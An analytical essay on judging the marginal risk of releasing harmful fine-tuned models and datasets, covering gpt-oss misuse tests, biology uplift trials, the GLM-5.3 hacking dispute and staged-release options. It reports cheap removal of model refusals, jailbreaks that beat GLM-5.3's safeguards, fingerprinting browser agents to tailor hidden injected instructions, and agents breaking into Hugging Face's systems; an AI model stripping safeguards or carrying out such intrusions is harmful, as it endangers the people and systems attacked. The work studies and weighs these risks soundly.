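Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful use but not its rivals, because they lacked the capacity to do it for every model. They acknowledge that this underestimates the worst that someone could do with the others. Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60% on a test and an unmodified rival scores 56%. If the same training would raise the rival's score to 62%, the rival is the more dangerous model. The study's comparison is therefore cautious, because it overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to its rivals.

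Other weaknesses in the testing may have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The training data was fairly small and didn't cover every relevant skill, and the researchers gave the model only basic tools. They also didn't restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Restoring missing data worked cheaply for the protein language models described earlier. It might do less for gpt-oss, which performed about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced. Nobody has measured whether these weaknesses outweigh the advantage gpt-oss had over its unmodified rivals.

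The cybersecurity tests compared gpt-oss only with o3. They show that gpt-oss was worse at hacking than a leading closed model, but not whether it was better than the open models already available. The case for a small marginal risk is stronger in biology, where the tests compared gpt-oss with other open models.

A closed model is also an imperfect substitute for an open one. Criminals did not have access to the version of o3 that never refuses, which was available inside OpenAI. Someone who misuses the public version may have requests refused or lose their account, and may leave evidence for the police. Their real chance of success, p₀, is therefore lower than the unrestricted o3's scores imply, and the uplift from an open model of equal ability is greater. This matters less in the cybersecurity tests, which used the public o3. It refused only 0.7% of the time, although OpenAI could still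 have monitored an attacker's use.

In practice, safeguards on closed models may not be much of an obstacle. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices work on biology problems relevant to weapons with access to several closed models from 2025. Of the novices, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. But they were answering test questions for a study, and a real attacker would have to ask for help with more obviously criminal steps. Kapoor and colleagues recommend examining how well a closed model's safeguards work rather than assuming the model is safe. They point out that a provider can't easily tell an attacker looking for software flaws from a security professional doing the same thing.

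Small differences in benchmark scores may also be due to chance. One of the SecureBio tests had 101 questions. If two equally good models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 101 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 101) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percentage points. It is smaller if the models tend to find the same questions difficult, and averaging several tests reduces it further. Even so, a lead of a few points on one test is weak evidence that a model is more dangerous.

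A group that wants to publish a harmful fine-tuned model can avoid some of these problems by giving its model and the best public substitute the same tasks and tools, and putting equal effort into getting good results from both. If the model writes fraudulent messages, for example, people could rate messages from both models without knowing which model wrote them. This would measure the difference between the release and its substitute, though it would still be an indirect measure of fraud.

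### Testing people instead of models

Most of the tests in the gpt-oss study were harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker would find difficult. A high score shows that a model can correctly answer a well-written question, but an attacker also has to think of the question, notice when an answer is wrong, and do the practical work.

In human uplift trials, researchers give one group access to AI and a similar group only the internet, then compare their results on the same tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons, and one group could use a version of Claude without safeguards. A trial with groups this small can reliably detect only large effects, and this one tested planning,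 not laboratory skill.

The 2026 trial by Zhang and colleagues was larger, with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, and those who could also use AI were right more than 17% of the time. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with AI outperformed experts without it.

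The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.49 and novices with AI scored 0.25. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with it. However, an attacker who learns to trust the model more may do better than the people in the trial.

AI made no clear difference on a long virology task, where novices scored 0.53 with it and 0.58 without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given participants the published paper that explains the underlying method. The task also had other problems, including a section of the instructions that participants never received. If Zhang and colleagues are right, part of the benefit of AI is finding the right document, and the measured uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group already has.

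### Can novices do it in a laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and they had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory with no one to teach them. The tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence, though participants worked with a harmless one. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, while the other half had only the internet.

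The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Subject specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

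Participants with AI also got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those who grew cells successfully tended to do so sooner. This partial progress matters because a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks, but neither a benchmark score nor a count of who finished would have revealed it.

In the trial, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. About 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, even though the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, also identifies the interaction between people, AI and equipment as a likely point of failure.

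One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily get from text. If this was the main obstacle, more accurate models might not help novices much. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, including the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a 2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

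Better advice on paper doesn't prove that novices would now succeed. Showing that would take another trial. But the 2025 result is no longer good evidence that a newly released model would be harmless, and Hong and colleagues caution against using that result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who need less help with practical work and may be able to use a model for more ambitious projects. Anthropic has since run trials on virology protocols and on a catastrophic biological scenario, according to its system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's assessment of a later version, urged it to run larger human evaluations.

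Evidence from studies of people can be much more limited for hacking. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one IT professional who was new to hacking competitions and used AI to take part, and compared this person's results with those of other competitors. The case suggests that AI can help a beginner get started, but with only one participant, nobody can separate the AI's effect from the person's existing skills.

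### From a trial to a release decision

Both p₁ and p₀ refer to success in causing harm. Laboratory work is only one requirement for that, so a higher success rate in a laboratory does not translate directly into more harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. In their judgement, which is not a measurement, that result was associated with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

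These trials also don't measure exactly what a group needs to know before a release. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "uplift" most often means a change in human performance due to AI access. The trials described here accordingly compare people who have AI with people who don't. But the best substitute for a new model may be another AI model, so measuring marginal uplift would require a comparison with participants who use that substitute.

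Such a trial would need far more people, because two good models are likely to produce similar results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

people, if each person attempts one task. Detecting a rise from 5% to 17%, similar to the one that Zhang and colleagues found, takes about 103 people per group. If the best public model already brings people to 17% and the new one would bring them to 20%, the trial needs about 2,600 per group. An improvement of three percentage points could still matter a great deal if success meant a pandemic.

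Few groups could afford a study like the laboratory trial with 153 people, which cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year, according to a post by one of its researchers (METR, 2026). Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once the laboratory and participants are in place. But four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

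The post therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker benchmarks are reliable. A company that hosts its model could release it between trials and tighten the safeguards if the next result was worrying. The post adds that this doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed, so a group that publishes a model's weights has to decide with the evidence it has at the time.

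## When does the argument that equivalent material already exists fail?

A group that can't run a trial may still argue that its release is safe because similar material is already public. In the strongest version of this argument, a malicious user needs only one good source, so a new release doesn't raise their chance of success if they can already download an equally useful model or dataset. Withholding the release would therefore stop no malicious users, but it would burden honest researchers, who often need the exact material behind a paper to check its results.

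The argument is convincing for many non-refusing models, since thousands are already public, according to counts by Casper and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues. A group that removes the refusals from a well-known older model and publishes the result adds one more to those thousands. Tse and colleagues point out that attackers who want to remove refusals themselves don't have to collect harmful training examples, because they can prompt the safety-trained model to write them.

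*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) gives a closely related reason for releasing a dataset. It shows that a website can work out which language model is operating a visitor's browser. The researchers had 14 models carry out search and shopping tasks on real websites while a small script recorded every click, scroll and keystroke. A simple classifier trained on the recordings identified the models with a score of up to 96%, on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. An attacker who runs a website could use this to show each model the hidden instructions most likely to fool it.

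The researchers published the recordings and their code without restrictions. They argue that anyone can train such a classifier from a small number of recordings, so restricting access would hinder defenders "without materially affecting an adversary's ability to reproduce the attack". Their results support this. Training on less than a third of the recordings gave nearly the full accuracy, collecting them took three days, and making another set with different browsing software cost 680 dollars. A classifier trained on recordings from one browsing program did little better than chance on the other, so an attacker would often have to make new recordings anyway.

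One weakness of this argument is that the recordings are easy to make partly because the same group published the code for making them. A group can't use its own code as proof that its data adds nothing. This matters little here because the browsing programs were already public and the recording script is simple.

### What makes two datasets equivalent?

For a malicious user, existing material is equivalent only if it enables the same harm, is as good, costs no more, takes no more skill to use, is as easy to find, and will stay useful for as long. People who say that similar material exists often mean only that it covers the same topic.

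Suppose a group that studies fraud wants to publish 5,000 conversations in which a model poses as a bank's security department. The group kept only the conversations that volunteers rated as convincing. A collection of 50,000 scam emails from people's spam folders is already public. The datasets and the details below are invented.

| Condition | Existing scam emails | New conversations | Does the existing dataset match? |
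|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Bulk emails that ask for money | Live chats that talk people into approving a transfer | No |
| Quality | Mostly crude, and many never got past a spam filter | All convinced volunteers | No |
| Cost | Free | Free | Yes |
| Skill required | Users must clean the text and turn it into training examples | Ready for common training software | Not for beginners |
| Ease of finding | On a popular dataset site | On the same site | Yes |
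| Expected lifespan | Banks already warn customers about these scams | Useful until banks change their procedures | No |

If the group wrote that "similar scam datasets are already public", it would be right that the topic is similar, but it would wrongly imply that the existing dataset provides similar uplift. The existing dataset meets only the conditions on cost and ease of finding, which are the easiest to check.

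Some differences between the group's dataset and existing ones don't help criminals. If the group added only a label naming the psychological technique in each message, scientists would gain a lot and fraudsters very little. The group therefore has to compare how useful the datasets would be to a criminal.

Whether the argument fails also depends on who would use the material. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run whatever they can download, from skilled developers, professional teams, and attackers with resources comparable to an AI developer's. A professional team could clean up the old emails quickly, so it gains little from a ready-made dataset. It could also train a model on the emails and upload it, giving ordinary users a substitute they could never have made themselves. But ordinary users don't have that substitute until someone uploads it, so a group shouldn't count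 it as existing before then.

Public material can also disappear. If the hosting site deletes the old emails a month after the group publishes its own dataset, the new dataset becomes the best source available. The group's reason for publishing no longer holds, but it cannot take back the copies others have already downloaded.

### Public facts can be more useful once someone collects them

A dataset made up entirely of public facts can still make harm easier. A burglar could find a family's address on one website, the make of its alarm in a product review and the dates of its holiday on a social network. Someone who puts all three on one page spares the burglar most of the research, even though each fact was already public.

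Sorting the facts can help even more than collecting them. Suppose the internet contains 100 versions of a harmful procedure, of which only five work, and each takes a week to test. Someone who tries them in random order will find the first working version after an average of

(100 + 1) ÷ (5 + 1) ≈ 17 weeks

A dataset that contains only the five working versions cuts this to one week, although every word of it was already public.

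A group that argues the facts it releases are already public should consider how much work it added to them. Copying existing files unchanged saves others little effort, but if the group's specialists collected scattered facts, corrected the errors and tested the results, a malicious user benefits from that work too.

### Missing knowledge is harder to replace than willingness

Datasets that supply knowledge a model lacks can be much more valuable to an attacker than datasets that make it more willing to help with something it already knows. The best evidence for this difference comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

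The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing text on biology that might be relevant to weapons. A program flagged any training document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist terms. The strictest version of the filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to identify the harmless documents among those flagged and keep them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

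They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million words) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of this kind of attack.

By contrast, an attacker needs little data to undo refusal training and can choose from many sources. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering training data can durably keep whole fields of science out of a model, but can't durably control simple tendencies such as whether it refuses harmful requests. Another dataset that removes refusals is therefore likely to have good substitutes, while a well-chosen dataset that fills a gap in a model's knowledge may have none. The protein language models described earlier support this, because retraining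 them was cheap once researchers had the right data.

An attacker has no reason to fill the gaps in a filtered model if an equally capable unfiltered one is public. The uplift from gap-filling data therefore depends on which models people can download. If developers begin to filter all their strongest open models, an old dataset could become more dangerous than it was when it was released.

Filtering also has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack combining fine-tuning with retrieval. A good collection of documents may therefore help an attacker who never trains a model on it. The models in the study were also small, and filtering seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss, so the results may not carry over to every model.

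O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering and evaluation code, their training data mixtures and a set of models, including one trained on unfiltered data. The equivalence argument works well for the unfiltered model, because anyone who wanted help with biology could already download a better one. The researchers stopped training it once it could answer half the questions on a public four-option biology test, and did not try to match the best models of its size.

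They built the filter using a collection of 24,453 specialist documents made by another group, which shares it only with people who register. That restriction makes more sense than withholding the unfiltered model would, because someone would need a ready-made collection of relevant text to teach the filtered model what the filter had removed.

### Ten small releases can add up to a large one

Even a correct comparison with existing material can give a misleading picture if everyone repeats it. Suppose a rule forbids any release that raises a malicious user's chance of success by more than three percentage points over the best available substitute. At first the chance is 5%. A new model raises it to 7%, which is within the limit. The next model raises it from 7% to 9%, and its developer compares it with the 7% model, so it also passes. After ten such releases the chance is 25%. Each release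 added two points, but together they added

10 × 2 = 20 percentage points

In the earlier example of 1,000 fraudsters and losses of 2,000 dollars per victim, each release would add 40,000 dollars to expected losses, and all ten together would add 400,000 dollars.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that "layering minor marginal risk upon minor marginal risk" could eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. Tse and colleagues give the same warning about open-weight models and recommend that developers periodically check whether the total risk has grown too large.

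People who defend marginal risk can fairly reply that Kapoor and colleagues never required the newest release to be the baseline. Their framework also allows comparisons with other situations, including hypothetical ones such as releasing the same model only through a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues also say that an assessment should anticipate how defences will change, and that open models may contribute to those defences. On this view, the problem is that people use the framework too narrowly.

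The 2025 safety report itself adds that better defences could keep the marginal risk low as models improve. In the example, suppose defenders win back 1.5 points between one release and the next. The total increase is then

(10 × 2) − (9 × 1.5) = 6.5 percentage points

That is much less than 20, but still more than twice the limit for a single release. The reply works only if defences improve that fast, and a developer who relies on it should be able to identify those defences.

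Accumulation also requires each release to improve on what is already available. Ten nearly identical uncensored models don't raise a fraudster's chance of success ten times as much as one does, because each model after the first adds almost nothing. The accumulation objection is strongest when models become steadily more capable, or when each dataset fills a different gap.

A fixed baseline would stop the series at the second release, when the total reaches four points. But if everyone compares new material with what existed in 2020, even an exact copy of a public model looks dangerous, although withholding it protects no one. It therefore makes sense to compare each release with the best current substitute, to see whether withholding it would prevent harm, and also with what existed at a fixed date, to see how much the risk has grown overall.

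### How far behind are open models?

Developers of open-weight models often compare them with the best closed ones. If the open model is well behind, they can argue that it adds little. This gap has changed quickly, and people who measure it disagree about its size.

For some time, the usual estimate was that open models trailed closed ones by six months to a year, and Zhang notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated it. Several more recent estimates are shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, put the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task the models can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated on 3 December that China's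 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A developer who argues from the gap can therefore get a figure nearly twice as large by choosing a different open model.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the skill tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. It matched a closed model from February on short, narrow tasks, but only a closed model from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

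Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than they do overall. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, suggests the opposite. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as good overall as a closed model released six months earlier, and as good in cybersecurity as one released four months earlier. These groups used different tests, and their figures don't all cover the same models, so there may be no single correct answer.

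Measuring the gap in months can also hide how much changed in that time. The UK institute reports that two closed models in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Open models from just before and just after such a jump might be only weeks apart but pose very different risks. Mozilla observes that the gap "resets every release cycle", so a comparison can be out of date by the time a developer publishes the weights.

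Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open models that are much less capable than the best closed models. This saves effort on weak models, but an open model can come to qualify for lighter checks simply because closed models have improved, even though it is no less dangerous than before. Their framework partly guards against this with "red lines" that don't depend on what other models can do.

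The gap mainly helps a group with a harmful fine-tuned model estimate how long withholding it would make a difference. Suppose the 20,000 dollars of extra fraud from the earlier example would build up evenly over a year. If an equally good public model appears after three months, the release is responsible for only 5,000 dollars of that fraud, which withholding would still prevent.

A three-month delay can be valuable if defenders use it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and gave trusted defenders access first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. The claim that others will soon have equivalent material is therefore a poor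 reason for immediate release when defenders can use the delay to fix known weaknesses.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ended this head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai considered it so capable that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of safety work, then published them under a licence that allows almost any use.

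Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported in August 2026 that Z.ai defended releasing its model, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai had added safeguards that screen risky requests and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics replied that such safeguards are hard to enforce after people download the model.

In Anthropic's assessment, published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious users, though it could also benefit defenders.

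*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports some of Anthropic's test results. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.6 percentage points, three times the difference. On another test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, Mythos Preview on 6%, and the earlier GLM-5.2 on none.

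People can use these results to support very different conclusions, depending on the baseline.

| Baseline | What GLM-5.3 seems to add |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | No clear gain in ability |
| Claude models with safeguards | Much easier access for anyone with malicious requests |
| GLM-5.2, the previous open model from Z.ai | The ability to take over some programs completely |
| An equally good open model that another company would soon have released | A head start, for as long as that would have taken |

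Mythos Preview is the wrong baseline for judging what GLM-5.3 added for most criminals, because Anthropic had not given them access to Mythos. In August they could use GLM-5.2, other open models, and closed models whose safeguards they could evade. Anthropic has a good case that GLM-5.3 added something to what those models offered. Its evidence on safeguards deserves some caution because Anthropic tested its own products against a competitor's.

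GLM-5.3 ranks lower in other assessments. Epoch AI's estimated lag of six to seven months, counted back from the August release, would put it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was behind the leading models.

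Writing in early October, more than a month after the release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert questioned whether any of this had led to much harm and saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that people who warned of disaster had made a testable prediction that seemed to be proving wrong. He thought even an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden leap in risk.

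Later that month, there was a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what lay ahead. He also gave an example of how far an attack can be from actual harm. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site.

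Neither the quiet month nor the wave of disclosures that followed shows how much GLM-5.3 added to what attackers could already do. Victims may take longer than a month to discover an attack. The disclosures don't show that criminals used GLM-5.3, and some flaws become public because defenders found them. Investigators would need to know which models the attackers used and what they would have used otherwise, which is hard to establish for open models.

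People also disagree about how much defenders benefit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right about different defenders, since a software company with its own security team can use a new model quickly, while a hospital may wait months for updates.

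GLM-5.3 is already public, and Vonk estimates that removing its safeguards costs about 1,200 dollars, so publishing a non-refusing copy would save a professional team little. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that the model has 320 billion weights, which take up 640 gigabytes at two bytes each. Even compressed to a quarter of that size, it would not fit in the memory of most personal computers. If a group transferred GLM-5.3's hacking skills to a model small enough for a laptop, it could not justify the release by saying that GLM-5.3 is already public, because most of the people who could run the small model can't run the large one.

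## What options lie between full release and secrecy, and who enforces them?

A group that is unsure about a release can publish part of its material, as METR did with its agent transcripts, or share the material with only some people.

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs researchers | What happens when one recipient shares a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted data | Use of the parts that the group removed | They can't study what is missing | The copy is as safe as the published version |
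| Access on request, with a person approving each user | Downloads by strangers | A wait, and perhaps a refusal | The new holder skips the approval |
| Gated download, with users accepting terms | Casual and anonymous downloads | A few minutes and some privacy | The copy has no gate |
| Licence that forbids harmful training | Misuse by people who fear legal trouble | Doubt about which experiments it allows | The new holder may never have agreed to the terms |
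| Hosted access | Use that the host can't see or stop | No direct access to the weights | Other people can train an imitation on saved answers |
| Staged release, with access widening step by step | Harm that the group discovers at an early stage | Delay for everyone in the later stages | A leak of the weights turns any stage into a full release |

A redacted dataset stays redacted when people copy it, but the other options work only while recipients keep to their agreements and nobody leaks or steals the weights.

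### Taking out the dangerous parts

*ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these options. To improve programs that detect online abuse of women and gender minorities, the team built a dataset of 3,022 labelled items in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. The items came from the social network X and from tiplines where people could forward abuse they had seen. The best existing detector caught 47% of the abusive Swahili items. One that the team trained partly on its own data caught 82%, but it also wrongly flagged many harmless items.

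The team replaced usernames and web addresses with placeholders. It also withheld everything labelled as doxxing, which means revealing someone's private details or threatening to. This protects the victims, but it removes a kind of abuse that detectors handle badly. In the team's tests, an OpenAI detector missed eight of 13 Swahili doxxing items, and the team's best detector missed four. Outsiders can't use the public data to try to improve on that result. The team did release its trained detectors, which may retain some of what they learned from the withheld items.

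Redaction can also fail if readers can fill the gaps. Someone could paste the exact wording of a post into a search engine and find the account it came from, even if the username has been removed. Rewording every post would prevent this, but it would make the data less useful for training a detector, which has to recognise abuse as people actually write it.

### Can a licence forbid harmful training?

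Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues prohibit anyone from using ALTO to train harmful generative models. The examples could plausibly help such a model write abuse in languages where detectors are weak. Existing detectors often missed covert hostility in particular, which a harasser might want to imitate.

Users must agree to the intended purpose before they can download ALTO, but the team released the data under CC BY, a standard licence that lets anyone reuse material if they credit its makers. CC BY gives every later recipient the same permission, so a person who gets the file from a colleague may have no duty to respect the ban.

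A group can avoid this problem by writing the restriction into the licence and requiring people to pass it on with every copy. Enforcing the restriction would still be difficult. If an abusive Swahili chatbot appeared, the team would have to identify its maker and prove that the maker had used ALTO instead of collecting similar posts from X.

The ban could also stop useful research, because it makes no exception for it. A model that a safety group trained to write covert abuse, so that it could test detectors, would be a harmful generative model. A careful group would have to ask for permission, while a harasser would ignore the ban. A licence is more useful against companies, which have reputations and money to lose, and it gives a hosting site a clear reason to remove a model whose maker openly broke the terms.

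### Choosing who gets a copy

Access that only requires users to accept terms won't stop anyone who is willing to lie. But it does give the group releasing the material a list of accounts that downloaded it, so the group can warn those users if it later finds a fault.

A stricter option is to have a person approve each request for access. *What the Model Cannot See* does this for its backdoored models. Someone has to check who is asking and why, and keep doing so for years after the paper comes out. A professor at a well-known university is also easier to verify than an independent researcher, so the process may exclude people who would have made good use of the model.

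Approval becomes less effective as the number of recipients grows. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of leaking the file, by carelessness or on purpose, regardless of what the others do. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but for any fixed risk per person, the chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients. Controlled access therefore works better for a dangerous model that a handful of teams need than for a benchmark that a whole field wants to use.

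A group can give each recipient a slightly different version of a dataset so that it can trace a leaked copy to the recipient it came from. This may make recipients more careful, but it can't undo a leak.

### Letting people use a model without giving it to them

Hosted access avoids handing out copies of a model, but many detection methods need more than a chat window. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues suggest that companies could adapt their existing fine-tuning services to support their detection method. An auditor would upload examples, the host would fine-tune the model on them, and the auditor would question the resulting model without downloading it. Researchers who want to examine a model's internal activity would need the host to provide further tools.

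Keeping one data-centre chip running all year for such a service would cost about 35,000 dollars, at the price of 4 dollars an hour assumed earlier. A research group could save most of this by switching the model on only for booked sessions, but it would still need someone to run the service and watch for misuse. Detecting misuse is hard even for a large company. OpenAI's safety checks, for example, let the insecure-code data through.

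### How Thinking Machines released Inkling

Staged release means widening access step by step and checking for problems along the way. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) sets out one version. The company had recently released the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was a model organism, but a group with a harmful model could use the same reasoning.

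Thinking Machines bases its decision to release a model on two tests. The first is whether the model is safe, including what harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can use it and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. The second is whether society is ready for it. Organisations need to be able to fix weaknesses early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers need time to develop better defences.

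Defenders need capable models to prepare, but wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. Thinking Machines proposes intermediate stages such as monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too risky to release now might become safe enough as defences improve.

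Thinking Machines mainly considered whether releasing Inkling's weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It does not regard matching those models as enough to justify release. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful ability easier to use. This usefully adds to the usual comparison of test scores, because two equally capable models can differ in how much they help a beginner.

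The company's tests covered dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The tests paired those requests with harmless lookalikes, so a model could not do well by refusing everything. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release: Scale AI on general misuse, Handshake AI on vulnerable users, FAR.AI on weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research on scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

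Inkling is a better example of testing before release than of gradual release to the public. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that the full weights were on Hugging Face and that customers could already fine-tune the model on the company's own service. The public therefore seems to have had no period of hosted access alone, when the company could have watched how people used the model before giving up control. Skipping that stage may be reasonable for a model that adds little risk, but we can learn little from Inkling's release about how well the intermediate stages work.

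The readiness test is also harder to run than the model test. A developer can measure how many hacking tasks a model completes, but to judge readiness it would need to know, for example, how quickly hospitals and small companies install security updates, which varies.

A small research group could use a simpler version. Before deciding whether to release a harmful model publicly, it could give the model to three teams that work on detection and ask them what a malicious user might do with it. Their answers would give the group more evidence for its decision, provided it was willing to withhold the model if the answers were worrying.

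### The NeurIPS safeguards question

The NeurIPS checklist includes a question on whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a "high risk for misuse". Authors can answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A", with space for a short justification.

In the NeurIPS guidelines for this question, "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risk. Under the guidelines, authors who release a high-risk model should provide safeguards, such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and that many papers don't need them, but it encourages authors to make a "best faith effort". The guidelines set no standard for how much effort is enough.

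*To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) presents a way to predict whether two AI models will combine well. The researchers answer "N/A", explaining that they release only code, with no new data or models.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues also answered "N/A", although they had trained models to misbehave and said they would keep any high-risk ones private. Their answer makes sense if the question covers only what authors release, but it fits the guidelines less well, because withholding a model is a safeguard. It would have been more accurate to answer "Yes" and explain which models they withheld and why.

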